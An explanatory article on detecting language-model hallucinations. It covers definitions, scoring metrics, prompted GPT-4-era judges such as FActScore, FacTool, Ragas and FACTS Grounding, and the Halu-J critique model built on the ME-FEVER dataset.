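# Detecting hallucinations with GPT-4 judges and with Halu-J, a judge that selects evidence and writes critiques

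## What a hallucination judge decides and how it is scored

A hallucination judge is a language model that decides whether anything another language model wrote is false or unsupported. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they are wrong, so readers can seldom spot an error from the wording. Researchers use judges to count errors when they compare models, and companies use them to screen answers. Many early judges were GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, prompted to look for mistakes. Smaller models trained only for this job came later. *Halu-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 7 billion parameters that sorts its evidence and writes out its reasons.

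### Faithfulness and factuality

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of a hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That definition suits summarising and translation, which always have a source. Once people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, researchers widened the term to cover any content that is false or that the given source does not support.

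The two halves of that definition are separate standards. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, whether or not the source is right. Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. Suppose a model has to summarise this invented news item:

> Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike on Monday, and the tower stayed shut all day. The operator expects to reopen the tower on Wednesday.

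Its summary has three sentences:

- "A strike kept the Eiffel Tower closed on Monday." The source supports this.
- "The operator expects to reopen the tower on Friday." The source contradicts this.
- "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." This is true, but it appears nowhere in the source.

A judge of faithfulness passes only the sentence about the strike, while a judge of factuality also passes the 1889 sentence. A sentence can also be faithful but false, as the strike sentence would be if the newspaper got the day wrong and the strike was on a Tuesday.

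Researchers call the Friday sentence an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. The 1889 sentence is an extrinsic hallucination, because nobody can check it against the source. If the model had written 1901 instead, comparing the sentence with the source would not have revealed the mistake.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often extrinsic additions are true. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those summarisers predate ChatGPT by more than two years, so their rates are out of date, but the result for human writers is more durable. The annotators also found hallucinations in 77% of the BBC journalists' own summaries, mostly because the writers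 had added things they knew. Maynez and colleagues concluded that true additions should be acceptable. Others apply a stricter standard. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a claim passes only if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document, and a claim that the reader cannot verify counts as hallucinated.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disagreements to an unstated choice of reference. For example, a model might be given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, be asked where he lives, and reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want the designers of every test to state what they treat as true and which source takes priority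 when two conflict. They also allow a third value, "unknown", for claims that the reference cannot settle, and do not count those as hallucinations.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" differently, for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and it treats factuality as separate from hallucination. For example, if a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination by this definition. The definition is hard for a judge to apply because it can read a source document but rarely another model's training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older meaning, in which the provided text is the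 reference.

Researchers disagree on whether an answer such as "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error does. They audited 91 papers and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, counted every refusal to answer as a hallucination, so a cautious model would look worse in their tally than under Kim and colleagues' definition.

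### From output to verdict

Some judges assess a whole output at once. Others work in steps, which Wang and colleagues describe as extracting claims, collecting evidence and verifying each claim. A claim is one checkable statement from the output. The evidence is the passages the judge checks it against, either supplied with the task or retrieved from a search engine or database. The verdict is a label of true, false or, in some systems, neutral. A judge may also write a critique explaining the verdict, which helps a reader find the error and check the reasoning.

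Splitting an output into claims is useful because true and false statements often share a sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company took in $2.1 billion and missed analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion, but a model's summary says the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. A single label for that sentence would not show that the revenue is right and only the comparison is wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such mixtures in 40% of the sentences in biographies that ChatGPT wrote.

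A verdict only shows whether the evidence given to the judge supports the claim, so a judge with the wrong passage can mark a true claim as unsupported. Human annotators made the same mistake when Min and colleagues had biographies checked against Wikipedia. Of 30 claims marked as unsupported that the researchers re-examined, three were mislabelled, typically because the person's own page lacked the supporting fact. For example, one biography correctly said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, but that fact appeared on the newspaper's page instead of his.

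Evaluators must also decide how to combine verdicts on individual claims into a verdict on the whole output. Min and colleagues report the share of claims that the evidence supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT's biographies in 2023. Chen and colleagues instead give the whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences receives, so one contradicted sentence makes the answer unfaithful. That rule makes sense where a single error does harm, but it produces more false alarms. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would label about half of all error-free biographies of that length unfaithful.

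### Why language models took on the job

Before language models were good enough to judge outputs, researchers scored them by counting the words they shared with a reference text. ROUGE is the best-known score of this kind. Word overlap is a poor test of whether a text is faithful to its source. In the Eiffel Tower item, the sentence that wrongly gives Friday as the reopening day shares eight of its nine words with the source, while a correct paraphrase might share almost none. Maynez and colleagues measured how closely automatic scores followed human ratings of faithfulness, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. ROUGE reached between 0.16 and 0.20. A classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another reached 0.43, which was early evidence that detecting hallucinations requires a method sensitive to meaning.

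Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with a language model judge, GPT-4o mini, on 200 short answers to factual questions, which three people had labelled. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers, but 74% of the answers the judge flagged were actually wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE flagged. ROUGE also marked down almost any answer longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), whether or not it was correct. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the size of the gap does not carry over to ordinary answers, but the earlier work found a gap in the same direction.

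Human checking avoids the word-counting problem, but it is expensive and annotators make mistakes. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each short biography checked. At that price, checking the 6,500 biographies they later scored automatically would have cost $26,000. Longer documents are harder to check. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds to check answers against documents of up to 94,000 characters. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The team collected up to six labels for some sentences. Human labels remain the standard for testing judges, including on borderline cases where people dispute the right label, but few projects can afford them for every output.

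### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge reads 100 summaries, of which 10 contain hallucinations. It flags 7 of the 10 and misses 3. It also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 summaries and passes 81. The table gives the usual measures for this judge, for one that never flags anything, and for the first judge on a set where half the summaries contain hallucinations.

| Measure | How to calculate it | This judge, 10 in 100 | Never flags, 10 in 100 | This judge, 50 in 100 |
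|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | hallucinations caught ÷ all hallucinations | 7/10 = 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Specificity | sound summaries passed ÷ all sound summaries | 81/90 = 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 88/100 = 88% | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Precision | hallucinations caught ÷ all flags | 7/16 = 44% | undefined | 88% |
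| F1 | 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + misses) | 14/26 = 0.54 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.47 | 0 | 0.60 |

Because most summaries are sound, a judge that passes every summary can have higher accuracy than one that detects hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Kappa measures how much the judge's verdicts agree with the truth beyond what chance would produce. Here they agree on 88 of the 100 summaries. The judge flags 16% of summaries and 10% really contain hallucinations, so verdict and truth would agree by chance on a flag 1.6% of the time (0.16 × 0.10) and on a pass 75.6% of the time (0.84 × 0.90), or 77.2% in total. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it: (88 − 77.2) ÷ (100 − 77.2), or 0.47.

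The last column of the table matters most for reading published results. The judge is as good as before, but its precision doubles and its F1 rises from 0.54 to 0.78 only because hallucinations are more common. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem this causes with two real judges of policy violations, tested on 1,000 outputs of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and the second had 57% and 92%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and F1, even though it missed far more violations. The first scored higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

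Collot and colleagues favour balanced accuracy because people use judges to compare models. The judge in the worked example reports a hallucination rate of 16% when the true rate is 10%. For a second model with a true rate of 20%, it would report 22%. The 10-point gap between the models shrinks to 6 points, a factor of 0.6, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity on another scale, so a judge that scores higher on it preserves more of the difference between models. Knowing both of the judge's error rates also makes it possible to correct the rates it reports. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it measures agreement between two labellers, when the aim is to match the truth. That objection is weaker when the "truth" is itself one person's opinion. Someone who has to read every flagged summary will care most about precision, because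 9 of the 16 summaries this judge flags per 100 from the first model would be false alarms.

### Where evidence about judges comes from

All of these scores require outputs with known correct labels, and the easiest way to get them is to plant hallucinations, which means putting mistakes into a text on purpose. Tests with planted hallucinations show whether a judge catches the kind of error the test's builder thought of. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on HaluEval, a set of wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on that set. They also trained it on each of two sets of natural hallucinations, which are mistakes that models made while doing ordinary tasks, and there its F1 was no higher than 0.67.

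Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, did about as well on the natural errors in RAGTruth as on the planted errors in HaluEval, with balanced accuracy of 83% and 82%. Its F1 was lower on RAGTruth, at 0.62 against 0.83, because F1 depends on how many of the answers contain hallucinations. Half the HaluEval answers do, while the published scores imply that only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers do. The trained detector's balanced accuracy fell from above 99% to about 81%, probably because it had learned to recognize signs of planted errors. On TRIVIA+, the other natural set, which has much longer documents, the prompted judge scored about 77%.

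Comparisons with human labels on natural errors are closer to ordinary use, provided people actually wrote the labels. Chen and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt included three examples. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels that a language model had produced from the same basic prompt without the examples, but 0.69 against human labels. The judge and the machine-made labels apparently came from the same model, so the higher score largely reflects the consistency of that model's output, including its mistakes. The small trained detector, built on a different model, gained much less from the machine-made labels, scoring 0.71 against them and 0.66 against human labels.

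Neither sort of test explains why a judge errs. To find out, experimenters keep the outputs the same, change one thing, such as the prompt or the order of the passages, and see which verdicts change. Training experiments compare two versions of a judge that differ in one part of their training, such as practice at writing critiques. The difference in their scores measures the effect of that part on that test. Outputs from deployed systems reflect the real mix of tasks and errors, but staff who review only the flagged outputs can measure a judge's precision but not its sensitivity. In the worked example, they would find the 9 false alarms but miss the 3 hallucinations the judge did not flag.

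## How GPT-4 and later models are prompted to find hallucinations

A prompted judge is an ordinary chat model given written instructions, which depend on what evidence is available. The judge may have only a question and an answer, or it may have a source document, such as the article behind a summary. In other cases, software may search Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim and paste them into the prompt. When there is evidence, the judge can check the whole output against it at once or check one claim at a time.

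### Judging without evidence

People often have to assess an answer without knowing which model wrote it or what sources it used. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, give the example of a social media platform checking text that its users upload. The simplest prompt is the claim followed by "True or False?", which Min and colleagues tried in 2023. The judge then relies on what it learned in training. In their tests, the judge accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. It still accepted the claim when given retrieved passages, so evidence does not always correct a wrong assumption.

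Invented references are especially hard for GPT-4 to spot from memory. *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 186 citations that ChatGPT wrote, of which only 33 were correct. When GPT-4 worked from memory, with three solved examples in its prompt, only 23% of the citations it accepted were correct. When software first looked up each title in Google Scholar, all the accepted citations were correct.

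Human-like Criteria Probing, which Yang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, also works without evidence, but it breaks the judgment into parts:

1. The judge writes criteria that suit the question, drawing on five broad headings: factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social.
2. It gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 100%.
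3. It explains how the answer does on each criterion and gives a score from 1 to 10.
4. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
5. Software repeats the whole process five times and averages the totals.

In one example, the judge scored the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It gave 60% of the weight to factual grounding and 20% each to temporal consistency and semantic precision. It recalled that the games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gave the answer a total of 1 out of 10. That total does not fit the formula well, because the judge found no temporal problem and any score above 1 for temporal consistency would have raised the total above 1. The written criteria may therefore only roughly reflect how the model reached its score.

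The judge in this method is Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and most of its accuracy comes from extra training. Yang and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the judge did this 56% of the time with a plain self-evaluation prompt, 67% with the criteria prompt, and 86% with the criteria prompt and training. During training, the judge received more reward the closer its total score was to a target, which software calculated from the answer's similarity to a reference answer.

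Using the same similarity measure for the test labels probably inflated the judge's score. When Yang and colleagues used the larger model DeepSeek-V3 for the labels instead, the judge scored 80%, and its lead over SAPLMA, an older detector, shrank from 7.7 points to 0.4. Unlike SAPLMA, however, the criteria judge needs only text and works without access to a language model's internal activity. Averaging five runs rather than using one added about a point on TriviaQA, but Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that a single run is good enough in practice.

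### Judging a whole output against its source

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, wrote an early and widely copied prompt for checking summaries. It begins "Decide if the following summary is consistent with the corresponding article" and explains that the article must support everything in the summary. After the article and summary, one version asks for a yes or no. The other ends "Explain your reasoning step by step then answer (yes or no) the question", so that the model writes out its comparison before giving a verdict.

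ChatGPT did not always give a plain yes or no. Luo and colleagues counted replies such as "partially consistent" as inconsistent, following their definition. They also tried adding solved examples to the prompt but dropped them because the results were unstable.

A more detailed prompt comes from Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a Google test of whether models keep to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The judge receives the user's request, the document and the response. It returns its findings in JSON, a text format that software can read easily, with one entry for each sentence of the response. Each entry has one of four labels:

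- **supported:** the document backs the whole sentence, and the judge must quote the passage that does so;
- **contradictory:** the document shows that the sentence is false, and the judge must quote the passage;
- **unsupported:** the document does neither;
- **no_rad:** the sentence needs no evidence, as with a greeting or an opinion.

Every entry also includes a short reason. The instructions tell the judge to be very strict and to use outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". In the prompt's worked example, the document says that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no evidence.

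A response fails if any sentence that makes a factual claim lacks support. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts against human labels and kept the best one for each judge. The JSON prompt worked best for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a simpler prompt, in which the judge labels each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate" and then gives a final answer.

A model could pass this test by writing almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may agree with the document but doesn't answer the question. A separate prompt therefore checks whether the response does what the user asked, and responses that clearly fail this check are counted as inaccurate.

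### Judging claim by claim

Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed the prompts in *Ragas* for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and then answers from them. The first prompt contains the question and the answer and asks the model to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". The second contains the retrieved text and the list of statements. It asks for a brief explanation for each statement, followed by Yes if the text supports it and No if it does not. The score, called faithfulness, is the number of supported statements divided by the total. *ragR* (2026), a software package for the programming language R, includes a version of this measure with a language model as judge.

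The Eiffel Tower news item from the previous section, in which a strike shut the tower all day on Monday and the operator expected to reopen it on Wednesday, shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike on Monday. The tower stayed shut all day, and the operator expects to reopen it on Friday.

The table shows what a judge that made no mistakes would return for each prompt.

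| Prompt | What the judge returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, step by step | An explanation that the article gives Wednesday as the reopening day, then "no" | Inconsistent |
| Jacovi and colleagues, JSON | First sentence: supported. Second sentence: contradictory, with the passage about Wednesday | Inaccurate |
| Es and colleagues, statements | Staff went on strike on Monday: Yes. The tower stayed shut all day on Monday: Yes. The operator expects to reopen the tower on Friday: No | 2/3, or 0.67 |

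The JSON prompt locates the error in the second sentence, but its label also covers the correct statement that the tower stayed shut. The Ragas prompts single out the day as the error, but they need two requests to the model instead of one, and a mistake in the first, such as leaving out a statement, carries over to the second.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested versions of all three prompts on the same four sets of summaries. Average balanced accuracy was below 78% for every prompt, with either GPT-4o or the reasoning model o3-mini as judge.

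### Retrieving evidence for each claim

Many outputs come without a source document, so the judging system has to find its own evidence. Three systems from 2023 and 2024 established a way to do this claim by claim.

FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia. It uses InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to split each biography into claims. For each claim, a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The judge's prompt consists of those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". If the software can access the judge model's word probabilities, it compares those of "True" and "False". With ChatGPT, it looks for either word in the reply.

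Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that ChatGPT judged wrongly in this set-up. In 21 cases, the five passages contained no direct evidence for or against the statement. In five cases, other passages distracted the judge, and in only one case it was wrong despite having the right passage. Better search would not fix all 21 cases. To establish that an actor was not in a film, for example, a judge may need to read the whole page and see that the film is not mentioned.

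FacTool searches the web instead. ChatGPT first lists the claims in an output, each in fewer than 15 words, and GPT-4 then writes two search queries for each. In one of the prompt's examples, the claim is that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, and the queries are "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". The queries leave out Gates's name, which keeps the search from favouring pages that mention him.

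Software sends the queries to Google and collects short extracts from the results. GPT-4 reads them with the claim and returns its reasoning, any error it found, a correction and a verdict of true or false. Web search lets the judge catch claims that are out of date, such as a statement that Argentina, which won the football World Cup in 2022, had not won it since 1986. It also returns sources that disagree. Chern and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged a claim about Jupiter's density because some pages gave 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and others 1.326, which is the same figure before rounding.

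FacTool uses other tools where a web search would not help much. It checks arithmetic by running a short program and checks a citation by comparing its title, authors and year with its Google Scholar entry.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. According to Bang and colleagues, it also splits an answer into individual facts and checks them with Google Search, using a version of GPT-3.5 as the judge. *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Across answers, its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, compared with 0.82 for unsupported facts, so the change of search source affected the unsupported counts more.

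### What a claim loses outside its sentence

A claim can change or lose its meaning when software extracts it from the text. "It stayed shut all day", from the Eiffel Tower summary, can't be checked without knowing what "it" is. FacTool therefore prompts for self-contained claims with names in place of pronouns, such as "The Eiffel Tower stayed shut all day on Monday". A judge that has the news item can check this claim, but a web search would also need the date, because the results might otherwise describe a different strike.

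Splitting text too finely also causes problems. FacTool's prompt includes the example "Tinder only displays the last 34 photos". The sample answer splits this sentence into two claims, one of which is "Tinder only displays the last photos". Without the number, that claim means very little, and a judge could reasonably label it true or false.

Some claims only matter if an earlier claim is true. In one biography that Min and colleagues had people check, a model wrote that an actress had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which Wikipedia did not support. The next claim, that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show, was correct, but the annotators marked it irrelevant because counting it would reward the model for elaborating on its own error. They also used this label when a model that had to write about John Estes described the actor William Estes instead, even though the claims might be true of William.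 A judge whose prompt allows only "True" or "False" cannot mark a claim irrelevant.

An error can also lie in how the claims fit together. Chern and colleagues describe a problem in which glasses cost $5 each but every second glass costs 60% of that price. ChatGPT multiplied the number of glasses by $5, ignoring the discount. FacTool missed the mistake because it checks only whether each calculation is correct. A judge that reads the whole solution might notice it.

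### Combining the verdicts

Like FACTS Grounding, FacTool fails an output if any claim in it fails, so an answer with one wrong date gets the same result as one that is entirely invented. Its test set includes 50 ChatGPT answers to general questions, with 233 claims in total. Only 24% of the claims were false, but they were spread across the answers, so 54% of the answers counted as false.

Ragas and FActScore report the share of supported claims, which distinguishes those two answers but can hide a serious error. An answer about a medicine with 19 correct statements and one dangerous dose would still score 95%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, points out that the method assumes every claim is equally important.

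The share of supported claims also favours short answers, because a model can reach 100% with one safe statement. SAFE's combined score, F1@K, corrects for this by including a target number of supported facts, K. Suppose K is 100 and an answer contains 50 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones. Its precision is 50/60, or 83%, and its recall is 50/100, or 50%. Its F1@K is 2 × 0.83 × 0.50 ÷ (0.83 + 0.50), or about 0.63. An answer with a single correct fact would score 0.02.

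### Labels, scores, marked passages and explanations

Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but they don't distinguish a small slip from a complete invention. Luo and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for a consistency score from 1 to 10. Scores let the user choose the cut-off. A hospital might review everything below 9, while a company sorting casual chats might review only what falls below 4. However, a score of 7 has no fixed meaning until somebody compares the judge's scores with human labels. Es and colleagues tested a prompt asking for a score from 0 to 10 as an alternative to Ragas, and had to break ties at random when two answers received the same score.

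Marking the relevant passage makes a verdict quicker to check. In one prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the judge sees the full response but must assess one marked span at a time and point to the evidence. Another prompt adds a second step to the JSON prompt. In that step, the judge sees only a sentence and the excerpt it quoted earlier, and must answer yes or no on whether the excerpt supports the sentence.

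When ChatGPT acted as the judge in FacTool, it rejected the true claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States. Its explanation was that a man in San Francisco had created the cookie, which contradicts the verdict. It also rejected the claim that Sonia Sotomayor is a female Supreme Court justice because the claim did not mention that she was the first Latina on the court. Verdicts without explanations would have hidden both errors.

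A language model writes one word after another, so its explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Ragas and FacTool ask for the reasoning before the verdict. The FACTS Grounding JSON format puts the label before the reason, so unless the model has already reasoned before starting the JSON, the reason can only justify a label it has already written.

### Panels of judges

FACTS Grounding used three judges in its first version: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge's score was the percentage of responses it passed, and the final score was the average of the three, not the result of a vote on each response. The judges differed widely in strictness. On the public half of the test, Gemini passed 88% of the responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o passed 73%.

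Jacovi and colleagues used a panel because models tend to favour their own writing. In their test, judges rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average. Averaging the scores of three judges reduces this advantage to about a third of its size for a model on the panel, but a model from a company with no judge on the panel still gets no advantage. A response was disqualified as unhelpful only if all three judges found a major problem with it.

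In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the panel with two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. For another part of the test, which compares short answers with a known correct answer, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and averaged three of its verdicts. A mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 had ranked the models in the same order but cost more.

A panel of models can do worse than its strongest member. Tamber and colleagues combined four models by majority vote, counting ties as hallucinations, and included human-labelled examples in the prompt. The vote reached a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, while o3-mini alone reached 84.0%.

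### Which models have done the judging

Several of the best-known prompts for what is often called a "GPT-4 judge" were first used with GPT-3.5, which was cheaper. The table lists the models that gave the verdicts.

| Published | Procedure | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Luo and colleagues' prompts | GPT-3.5 |
| May 2023 | FActScore | ChatGPT or a version of LLaMA |
| July 2023 | FacTool | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 |
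| September 2023 | Ragas | GPT-3.5 |
| 2024 | SAFE | GPT-3.5 |
| January 2025 | FACTS Grounding | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2025 | Tamber and colleagues' comparison | GPT-4o, o3-mini and four open models |
| December 2025 | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| June 2026 | Human-like Criteria Probing | Qwen-2.5-7B with extra training |

Research on judges tends to lag behind the newest models. Chen and colleagues published their comparison of planted and natural errors in 2026 but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Cheng and colleagues were already testing Claude 4.5 Opus by December 2025.

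## How Halu-J selects evidence and writes its critique

Halu-J does only the last part of what FActScore and FacTool do. Other software extracts a claim and finds passages about it, then Halu-J reads those passages together and decides whether the claim holds. Wang and colleagues published the model in July 2024 to address three faults in earlier detectors.

Earlier detectors seldom explained their verdicts in detail. If a system warns a doctor that a patient summary contains errors but gives no evidence, the doctor may stop trusting it. FacTool asked its judge for reasons, but Wang and colleagues object that earlier work had not assessed how reliable such explanations were. Retrieval was also poor, as search tools return passages that have little to do with the claim, and these can lead a language model to the wrong verdict. Most systems then gave the judge every passage without separating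 those that settled the claim from those that only mentioned the same subject.

### The input and the three labels

Halu-J receives one claim and a numbered list of passages, and returns a machine-readable Python dictionary with two entries. The "reasoning" entry holds the critique, and the "factuality" entry holds the label, which is True, False or Neutral. True means that Halu-J found no hallucination. Despite its name, the "factuality" entry records the claim's faithfulness to the passages more than its factuality.

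Wang and colleagues define Neutral in two ways. In the prompt they used to create training critiques, it means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. In the prompt that accompanies their worked example, it means that the evidence supports part of the claim and leaves the rest undecided. If the evidence contains nothing about a claim, the claim is Neutral under the first definition but fits none of the three labels under the second.

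A strict test of faithfulness labels each claim as either faithful or unfaithful. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, uses some of the same claims as Halu-J's training data but counts only the supported ones as consistent. In the Eiffel Tower example, the sentence giving 1889 as the opening year was true but absent from the news item, so Halu-J should label it Neutral, while a strict judge would flag it. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer from Halu-J has to decide whether to count Neutral claims as hallucinations, which changes the hallucination rate.

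### Four steps in one critique

Wang and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. Halu-J sorts each passage as completely irrelevant, partially irrelevant or highly related.
2. It groups the passages by type, starting with the least relevant.
3. It analyses them. It dismisses the irrelevant ones, picks out anything useful in the partially irrelevant ones, and explains how each highly related passage bears on the claim. If a related passage is misleading, the critique should explain how it relates to the claim.
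4. It combines the analysis into a conclusion and gives the label.

Halu-J writes out these steps under headings in one continuous text rather than running them as separate programs. The most relevant analysis comes just before the conclusion, and the label comes last, as in Ragas and FacTool. Wang and colleagues also expect a fixed order to keep the model from overlooking passages.

When Halu-J classifies a passage as irrelevant, it writes a sentence dismissing it, but the passage stays in the prompt and could still affect the verdict. Deleting such passages before judging would prevent this, but a sorting mistake could then remove important evidence.

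### The Aegean example

In the paper's worked example, the claim is "The Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea", which the dataset labels False. Halu-J receives eight passages in shuffled order. The types in the table come from the dataset's builders and are not part of the model's input.

| Passage | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Dardanelles and Bosphorus connect the Aegean to the Marmara and Black Seas | Highly related |
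| 2 | Early civilization around the Aegean, including Troy | Partially irrelevant |
| 3 | The career of the actress Hayden Panettiere | Completely irrelevant |
| 4 | The Aegean Islands | Partially irrelevant |
| 5 | Possible origins of the name "Aegean" | Partially irrelevant |
| 6 | The sea's depth and area | Partially irrelevant |
| 7 | The films of the producer Judd Apatow | Completely irrelevant |
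| 8 | Traders often perceived the two seas as distant points | Highly related, misleading |

Halu-J sorts all eight passages correctly. In its critique, it dismisses passages 3 and 7 and classifies passages 2, 4, 5 and 6 as background on the Aegean that doesn't cover its distance from the Black Sea. It treats passage 1 as contradicting the claim because a waterway joins the two seas. It sets passage 8 aside because that passage describes historical attitudes, not geography. It then labels the claim False.

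Mistral-7B-Instruct, the open model from which Wang and colleagues built Halu-J, labels the claim True. It first writes that the evidence supports the claim, then mentions the waterways, and ends by calling the seas "geographically close", which contradicts its verdict. It doesn't discuss the misleading passage or any of the background passages.

Halu-J's critique is better organised and reaches the expected label, but it also contains a hallucination. Its conclusion states that the partially irrelevant passages confirm that the Aegean is close to the Black Sea. None of those four passages mentions the Black Sea, and the critique more or less states this a few lines earlier. A reader who trusted the conclusion would think five passages contradicted the claim when only one did.

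Even that one passage gives no distance. It shows only that the seas are connected by two straits, and the label False depends on reading that as "not far". A cautious judge could reasonably answer Neutral and be marked wrong.

### How the researchers built ME-FEVER

Wang and colleagues needed many examples of this kind to train and test the judge, so they built a dataset called ME-FEVER, for "multiple evidence". Its claims come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, without knowing which sentence it came from. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, so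 a fair number of the labels were open to dispute.

The claims are therefore planted errors and true statements in short, human-written sentences, not natural hallucinations.

To each claim and its original evidence, Wang and colleagues added three kinds of passage:

- Two completely irrelevant passages, which they picked at random from elsewhere in FEVER and compared with the claim by hand.
- Four partially irrelevant passages. GPT-4-Turbo wrote these about the claim's subject, with instructions not to support or oppose the claim, and GPT-3.5-Turbo expanded them to about 150 words.
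- Up to three misleading passages. GPT-4-Turbo received the claim, the evidence and the correct label, and had to write something that would tempt a reader towards the opposite label without contradicting the evidence or changing the right answer. It also wrote a short note explaining each trap.

Some misleading passages changed the right answer despite the instructions, so the researchers used GPT-4-Turbo again to filter them out. This left each claim with one to three highly related passages. If that count includes the original evidence, the filter kept at most two of the three misleading passages for each claim. The finished dataset has 3,901 claims, 2,663 for training and 1,238 for testing, each with seven to nine passages.

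This design makes the right answer easy to establish, because only the original evidence decides it. As a result, ME-FEVER mostly tests whether a judge can find the decisive passage among distractors, and does not require it to combine facts from several retrieved passages. FEVER itself includes some claims that do require this. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) reports that 16.8% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and that for 12.2% the evidence comes from different pages.

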